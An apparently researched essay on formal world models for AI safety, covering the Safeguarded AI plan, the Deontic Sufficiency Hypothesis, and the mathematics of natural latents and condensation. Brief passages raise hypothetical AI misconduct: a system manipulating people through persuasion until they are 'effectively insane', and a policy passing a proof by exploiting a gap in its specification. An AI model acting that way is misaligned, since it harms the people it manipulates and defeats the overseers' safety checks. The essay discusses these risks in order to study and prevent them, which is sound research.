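# Natural abstractions in formal world models and whether they can identify catastrophic outcomes

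## Where the hypothesis comes from and what it claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has high-level summaries, such as the temperature of a room or the species of a tree, that many different kinds of mind learn to use even though they leave out almost all physical detail. The hypothesis has practical interest for AI safety researchers because, if such summaries exist, people might be able to use a few of them to define mathematically what a very capable AI system must never bring about.

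In December 2022, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, made this possibility part of a safety plan called *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He conjectured that people could find a set of conditions on the future that they understand and that would make humanity's survival very likely, even though the conditions fall far short of a full account of human values. He called this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis (in logic, "deontic" means "concerning duty and prohibition"). His optimism came largely from work on the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings, which is one candidate for a natural abstraction.

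### A plan that ends in a proof

Dalrymple wanted a way to end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which somebody could build an AI system that destroys humanity, without taking a comparable risk. His architecture separates three kinds of work: describing the world and what people want from it, planning, and acting in real time. He took some encouragement from MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and uses it to plan. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, even though GPT-4 is far more general.

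AI services first draft a mathematical model of the world from scientific data, and human experts review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. Other AI services help people specify in the model's vocabulary what must not happen. Some of these services search for futures that meet every condition written so far but that people would hate, so that the conditions can be corrected. A learning algorithm then searches for a policy, a rule that turns past observations and actions into the next action, while a simulator tests each candidate against the worst cases the model allows. A checking program must confirm a proof that the policy meets the conditions. Representatives of the people affected review the result before anyone deploys it, and the deployment lasts only a limited time.

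In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie gave a longer account in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. They likened the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, and thought building it would be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Dalrymple agreed about the ambition but expected the project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis that replaced the 2022 post, argues for proofs because developers test an AI system on a finite set of questions, and passing those tests provides little confidence about questions they didn't ask. A proof can cover an infinite family of starting conditions, but it needs an exact statement to prove, and a statement about physical harm needs a model of the physical world.

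The plan rests on four conjectures. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can build an accurate enough model and understand it. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that an algorithm could establish high-confidence bounds on what a trained policy will do, with AI affecting only the speed of the check, not its correctness. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that training can produce policies that do not lock in their results beyond a set period. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the statement to be proved.

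Work on the tools has continued under the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with less emphasis on the original goal. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had dropped the programme's machine-learning strand because he expected general progress in AI to soon deliver many of the capabilities it was meant to develop. He stepped down as director after almost three years (ARIA, 2026). His successor, Nora Ammann, set out a new thesis in May 2026 under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*. She judged timely international agreement on such a workflow less likely than before and turned first to cybersecurity, where engineers can often specify what a program must do without settling what would count as a catastrophe for humanity. The programme's present work therefore does not directly test the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which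 remains a conjecture.

### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues placed the plan in a wider family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. The paper adds that the specification should encode the risks a society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, with too many possibilities rather than too few.

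A constructed example will make the vocabulary concrete. Take a sealed building with a ventilation system and people inside. Its micro-state, the full physical description, consists of the positions and velocities of all the gas molecules. With a volume of 1,000 cubic metres that means roughly 2.5 × 10²⁸ molecules. The people inside can ignore nearly all of this detail, but they cannot ignore the percentage of oxygen in the air, *p*. That single number is the abstraction. Fresh air has *p* = 20.9, and the example sets 19.5 as the lowest acceptable level. The safety feature is then

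*f*(*p*) = min(0, *p* − 19.5).

At *p* = 20.9 the difference is 1.4. The smaller of 0 and 1.4 is 0, so *f* = 0, which means there is no violation. At *p* = 17 the difference is −2.5, which is less than 0, so *f* = −2.5.

The ceiling at 0 is meant to remove any incentive for a controller to raise oxygen above the threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require that any specification be possible to satisfy completely, so that there is nothing further to optimise once it is satisfied.

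A trajectory is one complete history of states over a finite time. Suppose hourly readings of *p* run 20.9, 20.1, 19.2, 20.4. The last reading is fine, but the third gives *f* = −0.3. A feature defined as the lowest value of *f* over the trajectory records that violation. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, insisted on evaluating whole trajectories. He argued that if a score depends only on the final state, the ends may always justify the means. He also wanted the trajectory to include the system's actions.

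Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function that takes a world state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. An ordinary probabilistic model would return a single distribution, but sometimes nobody can defend one distribution over the others. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, it is called a credal set. Dalrymple describes his model as "infra-Bayesian", by which he mostly means that it uses credal sets.

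In the building, suppose that breathing lowers *p* by between 0.1 and 0.3 points an hour, in an unknown pattern. The fan adds 0.4 points an hour when it runs, up to the ceiling of 20.9. The controller reads *p* every hour and runs the fan for the next hour if the reading is below 20.5. When the fan is on, *p* rises by at least 0.1. The fan is off only when *p* starts the hour at 20.5 or higher, and *p* then falls by at most 0.3. So if the air starts fresh, no reading drops below 20.2, and the feature stays at 0. This argument covers every pattern of breathing in the range, including those no tester would think to try. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general the same way, with a model that permits a whole class of behaviours and a verifier that must check them all.

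Now suppose the fan can break down, with a daily probability that engineers can only place between 0.0001 and 0.001. The distributions in that range and their mixtures form a credal set. A cautious verifier uses the worst member, where the daily probability is 0.001. Over 30 days the fan keeps running with probability at least 0.999³⁰, or about 0.970, so the feature stays at 0 with at least that probability. The controller therefore passes if the specification requires 95 per cent, but this bound is too low to certify it if the specification requires 98 per cent.

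The same construction connects Dalrymple's features to the three-part framework, in which a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a model *m*. Here, that number is the smallest probability, over all distributions that *m* allows under π, that every feature stays within a chosen tolerance of 0. The verifier computes or bounds this probability, and people deploy the policy only if the probability is high enough.

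Every such guarantee is relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues account for model error with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, a policy that provably satisfies a specification over *n* steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.905 after 100 steps and about 0.37 after 1,000, so the guarantee weakens over a long horizon even when the model is good.

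The correction helps when the model predicts badly, but not when the specification omits a way people can die. If a heater leaks carbon monoxide into the building, the occupants die even though the oxygen percentage hardly changes and the feature stays at 0. This is a missed catastrophe, in which people die while every feature is near 0. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a harmless trajectory has a feature far below 0. A controller that must avoid many such trajectories will have few actions left.

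The 2024 thesis contains a specification of the kind that Dalrymple would like to verify for real systems. Let ω stand for one way in which all the unknowns might turn out. The specification requires that

P(for some person *v*: *v* comes to harm in ω with the AI controller, and would not have if the AI did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The formula's logic is clear and its number is exact, but it uses the predicate "harmed" as if someone had already defined it over the states of the model. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is in effect the conjecture that people can supply a good enough definition.

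### Four claims in one sentence

In its original form, the hypothesis claims that finite trajectories in the world model have a set of features, each with values in (−∞, 0], that meets three conditions. First, humans can understand the features. Second, if all the features are close to 0, people have good grounds for confidence that existential safety is very likely. Third, it is feasible, with high probability and with technology within the reach of science, to bring the features to 0, their maximum. Any one of these conditions could fail while the others hold.

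It is trivial that such features exist. For example, one function equals 0 on every trajectory where humanity comes through safely and −1 on all the others, so a value of 0 implies safety by definition. This function is useless, because nobody can compute it without already knowing which trajectories are safe. The claim that such features exist is substantial only if they must also be intelligible, meaning that people can write them in the model's own variables, read them, and check them against what they care about.

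Dalrymple hoped that, because of natural abstractions, the best formal representations "could be shockingly compact", just as *p* is compact compared with 10²⁸ molecules. He was also encouraged that programmers at Google manage to review an enormous codebase line by line, and that AI assistants can help people read formal text, though he warned that the assistants' explanations are often untrue and cannot replace an understanding of the text itself. Eight months later, he wrote in *A list of core AI safety problems* that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify, and that the hard part is connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can intervene.

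The claim that features near 0 imply safety is of a different kind, because no verifier can establish it. Write *G* for the event that all features stay near 0 and *E* for existential safety. Then

P(*E*) ≥ P(*E* | *G*) × P(*G*).

The proof gives a lower bound on P(*G*). The hypothesis has to supply P(*E* | *G*), the chance of safety given good readings under the policy in question. If P(*G*) is at least 0.98 and P(*E* | *G*) is 0.99, their product is at least 0.97. If P(*E* | *G*) is only 0.5, the product cannot exceed 0.5, even if the proof showed that P(*G*) was 1. Compact features do not by themselves make P(*E* | *G*) high. The oxygen percentage is a single number, for example, but it does not measure carbon monoxide. "Near" also needs a tolerance for each feature, because dividing *f* by a thousand would bring even a lethal atmosphere's value near 0.

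Keeping the features at 0 may not be possible. People die every day of causes that have nothing to do with AI, so a feature that counted all deaths would be far below 0 in any realistic future. Dalrymple proposes in a footnote that for an initial period, while the AI system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the difference made by its own actions would count. But a system that does nothing makes no difference, so it would score perfectly while leaving the acute risk period unchanged. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Dalrymple named this sort of paralysis as the most likely failure.

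He also predicted that if any of the plan's hypotheses proved false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for feasibility, because if no useful policy can keep the features near 0, no proof will be found and nobody will deploy anything. It is much less convincing for the step from features to safety, because a policy can still be proved to meet a specification that has a gap in it, and the gap may make the proof easier to find. People must then rely on a search, before deployment, for futures that satisfy the specification but that they would hate. That search is a form of testing, and it has the same weakness that led Dalrymple to want proofs.

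### The space for property Q

Dalrymple expected to find the features by way of a single property of trajectories, which he labelled *Q* and located in a "vast moral gulf":

all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ *Q* ⇒ don't kill everyone.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can write it down, but it serves here as the most demanding standard that a specification could try to meet.

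The arrows can be read as inclusions between sets of trajectories. Every future that honours all the principles of CEV must satisfy *Q*, and every future that satisfies *Q* must be one in which not everyone is killed. The left arrow therefore keeps *Q* from being too strict. "No human being ever moves again" might keep people alive for a while, but it rules out every future that humanity would endorse, so it cannot be *Q*. The right arrow fails if even one trajectory satisfies *Q* and ends with everyone killed. The right arrow matters more for a stop-gap, because a *Q* that wrongly permits such a trajectory may allow everyone to be killed, while one that is somewhat too strict deprives people of some good futures for a few years.

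The chain is still too weak to single out a good specification. The condition "at least a thousand people remain alive" fits it, because any future that CEV would endorse satisfies the condition, and the condition is strictly stronger than a ban on killing everyone. But it would also permit almost all of humanity to die and the rest to be held captive permanently, which hardly anyone would call existential safety. Dalrymple wanted more than the chain expresses. In his notes on the 2022 post, he described *Q* as a conjunction of many properties that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. Each added property makes *Q* safer but also moves it closer to the full account of human values that the plan was designed to avoid.

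He argues that there is room in the gulf partly by a comparison with hearing, which Kolly and Segerie report. Someone who understands nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. Hearing damage depends on a physical quantity that an instrument can measure, so the specification can leave out everything else people value in music. As a safety feature, this would be min(0, 80 − *L*), where *L* is the sound level in decibels.

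*What puts you at risk for Music Induced Hearing Loss (MIHL)?* (2024) gives the World Health Organization's exposure limit as 80 decibels for eight hours a day, while two American bodies set theirs at 85 and 90. Because the limit includes duration, the relevant feature is a property of a trajectory rather than of a single moment, and choosing the threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk. More important, the decibel limit protects one organ against one kind of damage whose mechanism doctors already understand. It supports the idea that a safety condition can be much simpler than the activity it governs, but it does not show that one short list of such conditions covers every way in which a powerful system could end human life. Dalrymple hoped only for conditions that hold for a few weeks, until people find something better. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on a partial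 solution for decades while a system with great influence carries out its task.

Some catastrophes may have no measure comparable to the decibel. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* raised the case of AI systems that argue so persuasively that all humans become "effectively insane". The commenter wrote that telling such manipulation from honest persuasion seems to require a specification of human values or a solution to the deepest questions of philosophy. If that is right, a *Q* that excludes this outcome sits at the far left of the chain, and there is essentially no gulf.

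Dalrymple replied that his system would never present people with arguments about what is good, only with proofs that a controller meets a specification. The specification would also penalise departures from the course the world would take without powerful AI, and the model would stay largely agnostic about how people behave, so the search should avoid plans that depend on propaganda. Dalrymple's answer relies on a measure of divergence from the status quo instead of a definition of manipulation. The commenter then asked how he would define divergence, given that any useful action has side effects that spread through the future. The post does not define it.

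## What makes an abstraction natural

Dalrymple expects safety features to be short and readable because he expects the world to have natural abstractions. He relies here on a research programme John Wentworth has pursued since about 2020, mostly on LessWrong. The name "natural abstraction hypothesis" covers several of Wentworth's claims. Hardly anyone disputes the mildest, others are bold, and existing theorems support only a few.

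### Several claims under one name

Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), split the hypothesis into nine claims and checked their reading with Wentworth. The least controversial claim is that the universe can be summarized well at all. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and follow only the voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an ideal logic circuit. In most cases the engineer's predictions are still almost as good.

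In Wentworth's physical explanation, things interact with what is next to them, so information has to pass through many layers to reach a distant place, and noise and chaos destroy most of it. A mouse fleeing a cat has no use for the movement of each of the cat's hairs, because those movements never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. The cat's position and direction do affect it, and they would matter for many goals other than survival. This is the main reason to expect different minds to keep the same information.

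Wentworth also holds that most cognitive systems draw on the same small stock of information, and that this information comes in nearly separate pieces. One observer of a rotating gear may track its speed, and another its mass or temperature, but nobody tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. A mind could in principle track only the blend *aω* + *bT*, where ω is the speed of rotation, *T* is the temperature, and *a* and *b* are arbitrary numbers. Varying *a* and *b* would give a continuous range of concepts. Wentworth expects minds to use speed and temperature and to ignore the blends.

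He also expects a general mind to be able to learn any natural abstraction when it becomes relevant, as a person who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. He holds that both people and machine-learning models use natural abstractions, though a larger mind may track things in more detail than people can.

The last group of claims is mathematical. Wentworth proposes that every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, which an observer could recover from many different parts of a system. For example, an observer can work out how fast the whole gear turns from any small patch of it, but can't work out the velocity of one atom from a distant patch. He does not claim that every function of redundant information is natural, since the blend of speed and temperature is redundant but not natural.

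Dalrymple's plan requires more than one of these claims to be true. If good summaries exist but have no sharp boundaries between them, the variables of an AI-written world model might be blends that nobody recognises. If people can learn every natural abstraction but have not yet learned some of them, they would have to study the model before they could write features in its terms. Even if all nine claims are true, there might be no natural abstraction that separates futures in which people survive from futures in which they die.

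### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021 Wentworth gave a precise meaning to "information that matters far away" with the Telephone Theorem, which recalls the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let

*M*₁ → *M*₂ → *M*₃ → …

be a Markov chain, which means that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In a physical system the variables could be the states of larger and larger shells around an object. Define the summary

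*f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) = P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ),

the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the first message after hearing only the *n*th. This summary keeps everything in *M*ₙ that bears on *M*₁, so that P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ) = P(*M*₁ | *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ)). The theorem is that *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) converges in probability to a limit as *n* grows. In words, far enough down the line, whatever information about the start has survived will go on surviving almost unchanged.

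The proof needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

It is 0 when *P* and *Q* are identical, and it grows as *Q* becomes a worse substitute for *P*. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 0.6, the divergence is about 0.03 bits per flip.

Jenner and colleagues, who wrote the first full proof, start from the mutual information between *M*₁ and *M*ₙ, which is the average number of bits by which learning *M*ₙ reduces uncertainty about *M*₁. This quantity never increases along the chain and cannot fall below 0, so it must level off. For large enough *n*, the information lost between position *n* and any later position *m* is therefore arbitrarily small. This loss equals the average divergence between P(*M*₁ | *M*ₙ) and P(*M*₁ | *M*ₘ), so the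 two distributions must be nearly the same.

Suppose the first player whispers two independent fair bits. Every player repeats the first bit perfectly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After *n* handovers, the second bit matches the original with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.66 after 5 handovers and 0.506 after 20. In the limit, the summary contains only the first bit.

This theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary, as Jenner and colleagues point out in their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still holds, but the summary is the entire message. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a system interact only through a low-dimensional summary, and he later agreed that he had claimed too much.

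The appendix also shows that copying need not be exact to preserve information. Suppose the players flip a bit with probability 0.1 at the first handover, 0.01 at the second, 0.001 at the third and so on. Every handover changes the summary slightly, but a listener arbitrarily far down the line can still guess the original bit correctly about 89 per cent of the time.

### Mediation and redundancy

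The summary in the Telephone Theorem depends on which chain one chooses through the system. Wentworth wanted a definition that needs only a joint probability distribution over the system's parts. One attempt was to resample the parts one at a time, each from its distribution given all the others, and to ask what information about the original remains after many rounds. If the parts are small patches of a photograph of a scratched red bicycle, the scratches soon disappear, but the colour persists because the rest of the frame still shows it when any one patch is resampled.

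His later definition is simpler. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent variable Λ natural over two observable parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation.* The parts are independent given Λ:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

To someone who already knows Λ, one part is no further help in predicting the other.

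*Redundancy.* Each part alone determines Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Mediation ensures that Λ contains everything the parts have in common. Redundancy ensures that it contains nothing private to one of them.

Real systems seldom meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε in each. For mediation they require

D( P(*X*₁, *X*₂, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε,

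which bounds the divergence between the true distribution and one in which mediation is exact. For redundancy they require H(Λ | *X*ⱼ) ≤ ε for each part, where H is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits that someone who knows *X*ⱼ still needs in order to pin down Λ. This is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares the truth, in which two copies of Λ always agree, with a model that draws each copy separately given *X*ⱼ. Both errors are averages, so a latent can pass with a small ε and still fail badly in rare circumstances.

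A coin of unknown bias illustrates the conditions. *X*₁ is the first 500 of 1,000 flips, and *X*₂ is the other 500. The two batches are strongly dependent, since 400 heads in the first make about 400 in the second likely. They are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately. If the coin is fair, the share of heads in a batch of 500 flips has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.022. One batch might have 262 heads and the other 241, giving estimates of 0.524 and 0.482. No finite batch determines the bias exactly, so the entropy condition needs a coarser latent. Suppose the coin comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 30 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent. Λ is now the type of coin, and guessing it from the majority in one batch has a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁸, so the redundancy error is practically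 0.

This result depends on the size of the batches. The type of coin is not a natural latent over two single flips, because after one flip an observer would still lack 0.88 of the 1 bit needed to identify the type. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two parts of 500 rather than 1,000 parts of one, because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

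### Why temperature qualifies and a molecule's position does not

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas in a sealed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the complete molecular states of two small, well-separated samples. At ordinary pressure, a cubic millimetre of air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. An observer could calculate the temperature from their speeds to within about 5 parts in a billion, and the other sample would give practically the same answer, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because collisions magnify tiny differences so quickly that the detailed motion in one sample doesn't help predict the detailed motion in the other once the temperature is known.

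The position of one marked molecule fails both conditions. Suppose the container is the building of 1,000 cubic metres from the previous section, and Λ is the litre of air that contains the molecule. The building holds a million litres, so locating the molecule takes about 20 bits. An observer who examines one distant litre will almost always learn only that the molecule is not there, and will still need almost all of the 20 bits. The molecule's position also does not explain why two samples have the same temperature, so the samples remain just as dependent after someone learns the position.

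The same reasoning applies across time. If a system almost certainly conserves one component of its state over some period and scrambles the rest, the conserved component is an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. This case is useful for a formal world model because the model's safety features apply to whole trajectories.

A natural latent can also combine several quantities. Suppose nobody knows in advance the building's temperature *T*, oxygen percentage *p* or carbon monoxide concentration *c*. If the air is well mixed, two distant samples agree on all three. Temperature alone would now fail mediation, because even once the temperature is known, low oxygen in one sample would still predict low oxygen in the other. The natural latent is (*T*, *p*, *c*), or anything that carries exactly the same information. A search for natural latents would therefore have found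 carbon monoxide, which the oxygen feature missed, but it would not have separated *c* from *T* and *p* or shown which concentrations are lethal.

### When one agent's concept translates into another's

Two models can make the same predictions with entirely different internal variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's variables determine its own. Their answer follows from a theorem that, for any two latents over the same parts, if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′.

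The exact case has a short proof. Once Λ is fixed, mediation makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal Λ′. If Λ′ takes some value with probability *q* given Λ, then *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) both take that value with probability *q*² because they are independent, and with probability *q* because they are equal. So *q* = *q*², which means *q* is 0 or 1, and Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is fixed.

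When mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two majorities agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Mediation by the bias is exact, so the uncertainty about the majority given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits.

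A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two exact natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, so they carry the same information under different labels.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part is the theorem above. For the "only if" part, Bob could choose *X*₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because once *X*₁ is known, nothing left in it can depend on *X*₂. He could choose *X*₂ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so her latent must be a function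 of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

In the coin example, Alice might think in terms of the type of coin while Bob keeps a full record of the first 500 flips. Alice can infer the coin's type from Bob's record almost without error. Bob cannot reconstruct his record from the coin's type, because the guarantee holds in only one direction. The direction that holds is the useful one for Dalrymple's purpose, because if a person's concept is natural and an AI-built model explains the same observations, the model's variables contain that concept, even if they also contain a great deal more.

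The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree exactly about the probabilities of the observations. Wentworth and Lorell allow errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in this agreement. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any part of the world that a system predicts much better than people do. The agents must also divide the observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way, and Bob's latent must account for all the dependence between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

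Often no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only when some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given that shared value. For example, the readings from two unreliable thermometers are related, but no informative quantity can be calculated with confidence from either reading alone.

The theorem also does not show that Bob will use the natural latent as a concept of his own. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this only informally. They argue that a predictor with little storage should tend to use the smallest mediator, and that one that must work when some inputs are missing should tend to use information it can recover from any of the inputs.

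### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat proposed a rival account called "condensation" in 2025. Wentworth looks for one variable that two parts of a system share, while Eisenstat asks how to organise a whole body of information so that people can answer questions about it efficiently.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. Each notebook behind the desk is tagged with every question it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch all the notebooks tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep that pile small. A notebook on differential equations should be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because otherwise the notebooks on those two subjects would have to repeat the same material. Ordinary data compression instead minimises the total length of all the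 notebooks, and it may produce a block of code that the clerk must unpack completely before answering any question.

In the mathematical version the questions become given variables *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ and the notebooks become latent variables. Each latent *Y*_A has a scope *A*, the set of given variables to which it contributes, and one must be able to rebuild every *X*ᵢ from the latents whose scope includes *i*. For a set of questions *B*, the score is

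score(*B*) = Σ H(*Y*_A | all latents with a larger scope that contains *A*),

where the sum runs over every scope *A* that overlaps *B*. The score can never be lower than H(*X*_B), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every *B*.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen independently from two words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". Together, the topic and words contain 4 bits of information, 1 for the topic and 1 for each word. The table compares three ways to store these bits by the number of bits read per question.

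| Question about | Minimum | Three whole words, no topic | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that files the topic under all three words is perfect. The last column shows that a correct concept with the wrong scope still requires extra storage, because word 1 then needs its own copy of the topic.

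Eisenstat's main theorem is also about agreement. If two condensations of the same variables are perfect, then for every scope *A*, the latents at *A* and above carry the same information in both. A more general version covers imperfect condensations and allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring scopes.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that any natural latent yields a simple condensation, in which the natural latent contributes to all the parts and each part's remaining detail contributes to that part alone. Conversely, all the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one part together form a weaker kind of natural latent, which an observer can recover from all the parts but one, though not necessarily from a single part. Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other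 then becomes a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

The difference is clearest in data with several levels. Gillen and Chiang use 36 points in a plane that form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two groups. Condensation gives a separate latent to the common shape, to each group's centre and to each cluster's centre, whereas a natural latent over a set of points is one undivided variable. But condensation separates concepts only when they have different scopes. If the given variables are complete samples of air from the building, temperature, oxygen and carbon monoxide all contribute to every sample, so condensation merges them into one latent. It separates them only if someone has already chosen separate thermometer and gas readings as the given variables.

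Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world, and that Eisenstat prefers to talk about what agents have in common. But Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics also gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from relabelling.

Condensation also has limits. Some distributions have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. The score counts how much text the clerk must fetch but not how hard it is to work out the answer. Demski also finds the rule about fetching every tagged notebook artificial. Finally, a perfect condensation requires each given variable to determine every latent that contributes to it. A coin's bias fails this requirement when the given variables are individual flips, because a single flip doesn't determine the bias.

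*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes that requirement by defining an "almost perfect" condensation, in which an observer need only be able to recover a latent from a large enough collection of the variables it concerns. In Eisenstat's example, there are many biased dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. Given enough observations of each die, the biases form an almost perfect condensation. Eisenstat expects two such condensations to match one to one if the latents also have sufficiently different scopes.

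Many ordinary concepts do not differ so much in scope. In Eisenstat's example of a visual scene, an observer who has seen none of a tree's branches may not know the tree's shape either. A random walk shows the difficulty precisely. One agent might summarise the walk by its positions at certain times, and another by its positions at different times. The two agents' variables do not match one to one, although a few of one agent's positions nearly determine each of the other's. This counts against the claim that natural abstractions come in discrete pieces, at least in systems with no clear gap between large and small scales.

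### Objections to the mathematics

The 2025 papers on natural latents and condensation answer some of the criticisms that Jenner and colleagues had published earlier. Jenner and colleagues objected that the earlier theorems described infinite limits, while the useful abstractions exist at moderate distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem meets this objection because it applies to two parts of a finite system and gives an explicit bound on the error.

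It also answers much of the complaint about missing proofs. In 2023 the results on redundant information were only sketches. One proposed theorem was meant to show that the details of a system follow a simple type of distribution once the abstraction is fixed. Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that his proof was wrong and that he thought the whole statement was 80 per cent likely to be false. The translation theorem does not depend on this result.

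Their objection that no theorem shows redundant information to be low-dimensional still applies to natural latents. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two copies of the same book, the whole text satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly, so the natural latent is as long as the book. The appendix to their post gives a similar example, a system that contains every variable twice, so all its information is redundant. The claim that useful abstractions are small is about our universe in particular, so it needs empirical evidence.

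All the definitions also depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are either both at position +1 or both at −1. Physicists use both the two positions and the centre of mass and separation to describe such a system. The system has a natural latent, the shared sign, if the variables are the two positions. It has no interesting one if the variables are the centre of mass and the separation, because the separation is always 0 and the sign appears only in the centre of mass.

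Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because interactions are local and no sensible agent would combine the states of several distant places into one variable. One of the three critics answered that it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though this combines the states of distant places. Later work makes the dependence on the division explicit but does not remove it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree on the division. Kirchner met the same problem when applying condensation to language models, with each word position in a passage as a variable. In random 12-token passages from the web, no method found shared concepts that reduced the score. Kirchner attributes this to using positions as variables and suggests that grammatical units might work better.

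The theorems also don't account for how a mind encodes its information. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A variable and its scrambled version contain the same information, but someone who has only the scrambled version can't feasibly recover the original. The translation theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but computing it might be as hard as reversing a one-way permutation. Condensation goes some way towards a theory of representation, because it rewards organizing information so that typical questions need only small subsets of it, as Demski says in *Condensation and relevance* (2026). But it doesn't account for how much computation is needed either. This omission is the most serious gap in the theory for people who must read a formal world model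 and check features against it.

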